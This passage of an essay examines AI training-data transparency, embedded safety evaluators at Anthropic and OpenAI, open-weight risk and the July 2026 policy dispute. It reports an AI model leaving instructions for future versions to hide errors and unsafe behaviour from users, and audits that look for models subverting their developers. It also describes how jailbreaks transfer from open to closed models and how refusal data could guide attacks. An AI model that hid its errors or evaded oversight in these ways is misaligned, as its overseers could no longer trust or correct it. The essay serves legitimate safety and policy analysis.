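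METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already done some work of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but couldn't have made them very robust.

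Private access also avoids some of the problems with publishing. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to safety with the public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. It would rather show the material to evaluators and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. An auditor can also read copyrighted or personal data without republishing it, which avoids much of the legal objection to releasing training sets.

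### From "employee-like access" to signed agreements

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access.

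According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications in their negotiations with evaluators on 5 October, though talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Both had reason to worry that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. But to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need the facts a company most wants to protect.

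Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises the main terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with six staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | No model architecture or customer data, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
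| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for attempts by models to subvert their developer, with six staff over four months | Relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with rewards, intermediate checkpoints | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold some information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
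| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted material. But METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's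 August risk report.

OpenAI's agreements are weaker than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) seems right to think, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the assessors are credible and the work is valuable, but that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

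Some of the terms are surprisingly good for questions about post-training. One claim Apollo will check is that training did not reward subversion. For this it needs the training data and rewards, which it will get for the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this includes the reasoning traces available from reinforcement learning runs. Ai2 hasn't published the equivalent for Olmo, so in this respect Apollo will see more of OpenAI's training than the public can see of a fully open model's.

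However, the published terms don't mention repeating a training stage with some of the data removed. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering Apollo the tools and compute for "independent testing", which could include small training runs but may only mean running more prompts. If Apollo finds examples that seem to reward deception, it may be unable to check whether they caused any deception.

### What the public has to take on trust

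The Hugging Face investigation shows how private access can go wrong even when both sides cooperate. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. According to the Reuters report, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They also disclosed that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring other developers from inviting evaluators. The main problem with voluntary access is that evaluators who depend on future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism, even if the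 company never asks them to.

The investigators also had limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A public release would let another team take as long as it likes.

Some commercial ties are closer than this. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, through Accenture's AI business Faculty, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only compute, equipment and workspace. It also plans to report every request for access that OpenAI declines,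 so readers will know what Transluce couldn't examine, though not what it would have found.

The more fundamental objection is that outsiders can't repeat a private audit. A team with no connection to Ai2 searched Olmo's training data and found copies of half the ZebraLogic test, and anyone who doubts the result can run the search again. Repetition also improves explanations. Two separate teams concluded that clipping is why random rewards help Qwen, and a third can test whether they are right. But if Apollo reports that OpenAI's training didn't reward subversion, nobody else can check whether Apollo overlooked something.

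But outsiders can't repeat a company's financial audit either, and investors still find audits useful, partly because US law requires auditors to register, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. A second auditor could also repeat the first one's work in private. So private auditing can work without public data, provided that someone other than the company decides who the auditors are and what they may see. In 2026 the AI companies still decide both. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't specify how to do it. Without rules on who audits and what they may see, a company can narrow or end access.

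### What the rules make public

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template covers every stage of training, including finetuning and alignment. Developers must give rough amounts of data, name the large public datasets, list the web domains they used most, and say whether other models generated synthetic data. They don't have to publish any examples. A summary for Tülu 3 would mention WildChat and GPT-4o, but nobody could search it for preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests.

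Two California laws require AI developers to disclose information, but neither gives researchers the training data. One requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets. The other, SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them. The framework must explain how the developer uses outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

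Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024.

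OpenAI's description of the training data for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini is typical of what companies disclose. OpenAI said the data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this a score of 0 for data acquisition methods. The description would be equally true of many other models, so a safety researcher learns almost nothing from it.

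Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta, long the best-known publisher of open-weight models, ranked first in 2023 but fell to fifth or sixth by 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* mentions that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

If outsiders can't study the training of closed models, they can study open ones and hope that the results carry over. The models in these studies mostly have between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The strongest closed models are far more capable and were trained differently, in ways that outsiders can't describe in detail.

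Attacks provide the most direct evidence that some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to find a string of text that made it stop refusing, then tried the same string on the closed models. The models evidently had similar weaknesses, though we can't tell from this whether they learned them from similar data.

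Some evidence also suggests that these problems don't simply disappear as models grow. Goodfire saw refusals weaken after DPO in models from about 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the distractor behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri studied was more common in the larger version of OLMo 2.

The Tülu 3 results suggest the opposite, because the safety average fell much less at 405B than at 8B or 70B. Ai2 changed several other things between the sizes, so scale may not be the reason. Still, extrapolating from the two smaller models would have overestimated the loss at 405B.

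Whether a finding carries over to another model may depend less on size than on the data and the base model. Random rewards raised Qwen's maths scores but did little for Llama models of about the same size. If a finding doesn't carry over between two 7B or 8B models, we have little reason to expect it to hold for GPT-6 Astra. The loss of safety during DPO may likewise depend on using a judge that rates helpfulness but not harmlessness. A closed developer might use a different judge or might have already fixed the problem.

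Some behaviours may appear only in more capable models. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A 7B model that answers one question at a time has no opportunity to do this. But OpenAI also saw elaborate reasoning about tests in its own models, which resembles the growing suspicion that Bharadwaj and Kirk found during Olmo's reinforcement learning. This similarity doesn't establish a common cause, but it makes the open model a sensible place to look for one.

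I therefore expect methods to carry over to other models better than numerical results. Searching for preference pairs that reward harmful compliance should make sense on any preference dataset, but the size of the reduction Xiao and Aranguri got from removing such pairs probably applies only to OLMo 2.

 

A direct test is now possible because Goodfire has worked on Ai2's data and will also work inside OpenAI. It could rank OpenAI's preference pairs with the method it used on OLMo 2, remove the highest-ranked ones, repeat the training stage on a small scale, and publish how the reduction compares with the one in OLMo 2. OpenAI would not have to release any examples. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and dataset that they can fully inspect, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. A fully open model could serve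 as the mock version, which would let other researchers check the method, though not the audit itself.

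## What are the risks and costs of publishing everything?

A developer can choose which auditors get private access, but once it publishes something, criminals, hostile governments and competitors can use it as easily as safety researchers can. The risk depends on what the developer publishes. Weights are a working model. Data is text, which may include dangerous information, private details or other people's property. Know-how (the code, settings and written recipe) is what another developer needs to train its own model. Public debate about openness is mostly about weights, so its conclusions may not apply to data and know-how.

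### Weights and marginal risk

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train its safeguards away. The developer can't recall the model, ban a user or see what people do with their copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that these facts don't show whether a particular release is dangerous. They use a six-step analysis to assess marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that only repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little.

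1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders both had such tools already. Open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused such harm and good defences were hard to find. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

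The low rating for cyberattacks should be reassessed after two years of progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, performs about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

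AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models completed it in 6 or 7. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which the best closed models reached in 20 tasks on average.

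These tests measure ability, which is only part of marginal risk. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do. A weaker model with no working safeguards could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses to help and reports suspicious accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

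The answer also depends on which models a release is compared with. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a worst-case version of the larger one with existing open models. They concluded that it might add slightly to biological capabilities but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. This comparison is reasonable for one release but can mislead over a series. If each of ten models is 5% more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds much, yet the last is 63% more dangerous than the starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation.

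At least one developer of leading open models accepts that such models need wider safety margins. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that pre-release tests should trigger action sooner for an open model because its developer can't add controls later. A few months earlier, CAISI (2026) had found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the US reference models, so Z.ai's practice hadn't clearly reached that standard at the time.

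### What data and recipes add

None of these tests measured what published data or recipes add, but the same six steps help us reason about it. A malicious user can already download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. With Ai2's full release, this person could spend millions of dollars to build Olmo 3, a much weaker model. So for most kinds of misuse, Ai2's recipes add very little risk beyond that of the weights already available.

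Publishing is riskier in two cases. First, some examples may be harmful in themselves, because a preference pair about a harmful request often includes an answer that complies. A developer can withhold the few that contain dangerous information and publish the rest. Second, a recipe could teach a dangerous skill. If a frontier developer published the tasks and rewards it uses to train models to break into computer systems, a capable group could use them to make an open model better at hacking. The low risk of publishing Tülu 3 is not evidence that publishing such material would be safe.

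A competing developer gains far more, as Amazon's team did when it built Rufus-Air on other developers' public data. People who want more competition will see this as a benefit, while others will see a risk that developers will rush and become careless, or that an authoritarian state will catch up with the United States. The concern about an authoritarian state barely applies to Ai2's current recipes, because most of Olmo 3's thinking traces came from Chinese models. It would be more serious if a leading closed developer published its recipe.

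### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Training away a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched the training documents for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

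The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For a third, the team applied the same filter in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

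O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

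The filtered models also resisted hostile training for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining generally fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

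Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both hostile training and supplied text. The team points out that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model. This weakness is therefore more worrying in a model that can find and combine scattered sources than in one that only repeats a paragraph it was given.

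The results come from fairly small models that weren't trained as assistants, and the test covers factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so Ai2 couldn't have used it to protect Tülu 3, which started from Meta's finished base models.

*Deep Ignorance* also supports publishing know-how about safeguards. Several leading developers had said that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so other developers couldn't copy the filters or judge whether they worked. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but the most sensitive collection of text they used, which another team had assembled, is available only to people who register. Developers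 can therefore restrict access to the most dangerous material and still publish the rest.

### Does refusal data give attackers a map?

Safety training data shows which requests a developer taught its model to refuse. A reader can count the examples on each subject and see which jailbreak methods they cover. If thousands of examples cover role-play jailbreaks and hardly any cover requests in a rare language, an attacker can guess that a rare language is worth trying.

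Publishing the refusal data for an open-weight model saves an attacker some time but not much else. Someone with the weights can already try as many requests as they like on their own machine, with nobody watching, and can remove the refusals. A closed developer has more to lose from publishing this data, because it can notice a user who is testing the model's limits and close the account. With the data, that user could plan an attack without sending any prompts.

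The usual reply is that secrecy also hides gaps from the people who would fix them. In the July letter discussed below, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies make this argument for open weights, comparing them to open-source software, where transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". The argument is at least as strong for training data. Xiao and Aranguri could link OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests to particular preference pairs only because Ai2 had published them. A closed developer's data may contain similar pairs that nobody has thought to look for.

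But the comparison with software fails for deliberate misuse. People who run a web server install security updates because they want to be safe, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime will keep the old copy, and the developer can't take it back. Repairing the data protects users of the next model, including honest users who switch from the current one, but it doesn't remove the weakness from copies already in circulation.

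The benefits of publishing refusal data therefore outweigh the risks for models whose weights are already public and whose abilities are modest. For a powerful closed model, a developer could publish the subjects the data covers and the number of examples for each, let vetted researchers read the text, and release the rest after retiring the model. The delay would make the data less useful to attackers, and researchers could still learn from it later.

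### Provenance, privacy and copyright

Ai2 left ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted, out of Tülu 3 partly because of its doubtful provenance. Those people may not have expected anyone to train a model on their conversations. Amazon's team was less strict about provenance with Rufus-Air.

Publishing real conversations raises a privacy problem even when their origin is clear. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and they paste in emails from others who never agreed to share them. Software can remove names and telephone numbers, but a job title, a town and an unusual diagnosis may still identify someone. If that person later asks for the conversation to be deleted, the developer can delete it from its own copy but not from the copies others have downloaded.

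Tülu 3's chat score fell sharply when Ai2 removed WildChat, a dataset of real user conversations, from the SFT mix. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally don't receive the user feedback and conversation logs that closed developers collect from their own services. A closed developer can also train on those logs without publishing them, if its agreement with users allows it, but an open developer has to publish what it uses.

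Text written by other models brings a different legal problem, because providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Recht argues in *Public Intelligence* that such terms shouldn't matter. AI companies say that training on copyrighted books is fair use (an exception in US copyright law) because it transforms the text, and he says the same must then hold for training on the companies' own outputs. This is a strong charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle the law, because fair use is a defense against a copyright claim and terms of service are a contract. It is also uncertain whether those terms bind someone who downloads a public dataset and never signed up for the service.

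In a later post on argmin, Recht, who is not a lawyer, says that a developer may buy a printed book, scan it and train on it as fair use, but would violate the licence by doing the same with the e-book. He calls the distinction "absurd and stupid" and describes the law as unsettled. Open developers still face a harder problem, because permission to train on a text may not include permission to republish it.

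The law also gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Recht recalls that the public learned about the use of pirated book collections through documents disclosed in lawsuits. A company that says nothing about its data may avoid a claim for years, but anyone who thinks Ai2 has misused their work can search its dataset. The developer that publishes the most is therefore the easiest to sue, even if its data has fewer legal problems than other developers' data.

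### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a political dispute in July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of US technology. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July.

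The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them, but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect. They defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful cases. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

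Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it releases the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, and thinks open weights may increase these risks. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, because the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

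He proposes to keep China from getting advanced chips, act against "industrial-scale" distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He speaks favourably of proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and startups. Such an exemption would probably cover Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

Both sides reject a ban and want targeted measures against improper distillation. They disagree mainly about who gains from wide access. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and gives biology as his example, because a virus may spread long before anyone can produce and distribute a vaccine. The signatories' best evidence comes from computer security. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against the July attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted security work. Each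 side may be right about its own example. Amodei wants to use pre-release tests to answer the question, but such tests mainly measure what a model can do and can't easily measure how much defenders would gain from having it.

Neither side says where ordinary distillation ends and industrial distillation begins. The distinction matters a great deal for open recipes such as Tülu 3, because GPT-4o wrote a large share of its training answers. Amodei has large, state-backed operations in mind, not non-profits like the one that built Tülu 3, but a broadly written rule could cover both.

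Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers could benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily follow them. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August. Amodei denies that protection from competition was ever his goal. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft's chief executive has promoted open models as a way to control costs. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show that either argument is wrong.

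Recht welcomes the letter but asks its signatories to support open code and an open corpus as well, so that the public could use the same training material as the companies. He considers closed models indefensible because they are built on humanity's collective writing, and says banning them would be easier to justify than banning open ones. His argument is mainly about fairness and the concentration of power. He doesn't discuss misuse in these two posts, so he doesn't answer Amodei's concern about biology there.

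In the letter, the signatories come closest to his position when they ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They don't commit to publishing any of their own data, and many of them sell or release models without the data.

### Who pays for an open recipe?

Keeping post-training data secret makes commercial sense even for a company with nothing to hide. Good data takes a lot of skilled work to produce, and a company that publishes it pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its competitors.

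Most of the complete recipes therefore come from organisations that don't depend on selling access to a model, such as the non-profit Ai2 and the university laboratory IFM. Nvidia is a partial exception. It has published post-training data, but it earns most of its money from chips, so it can profit when others use that data to train models.

The compute alone for a model like Olmo 3 costs millions of dollars. Recht says the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably trained models for less than $10 million, though he admits nobody has precise figures. He proposes that technology companies form a consortium to supply the compute, which would cost each member a tiny part of its reserves. Staff may be harder to find than compute, since closed laboratories can offer researchers far more money. A consortium would also have to deal with free riders, because a company that contributed nothing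 could download the same data on the same day.
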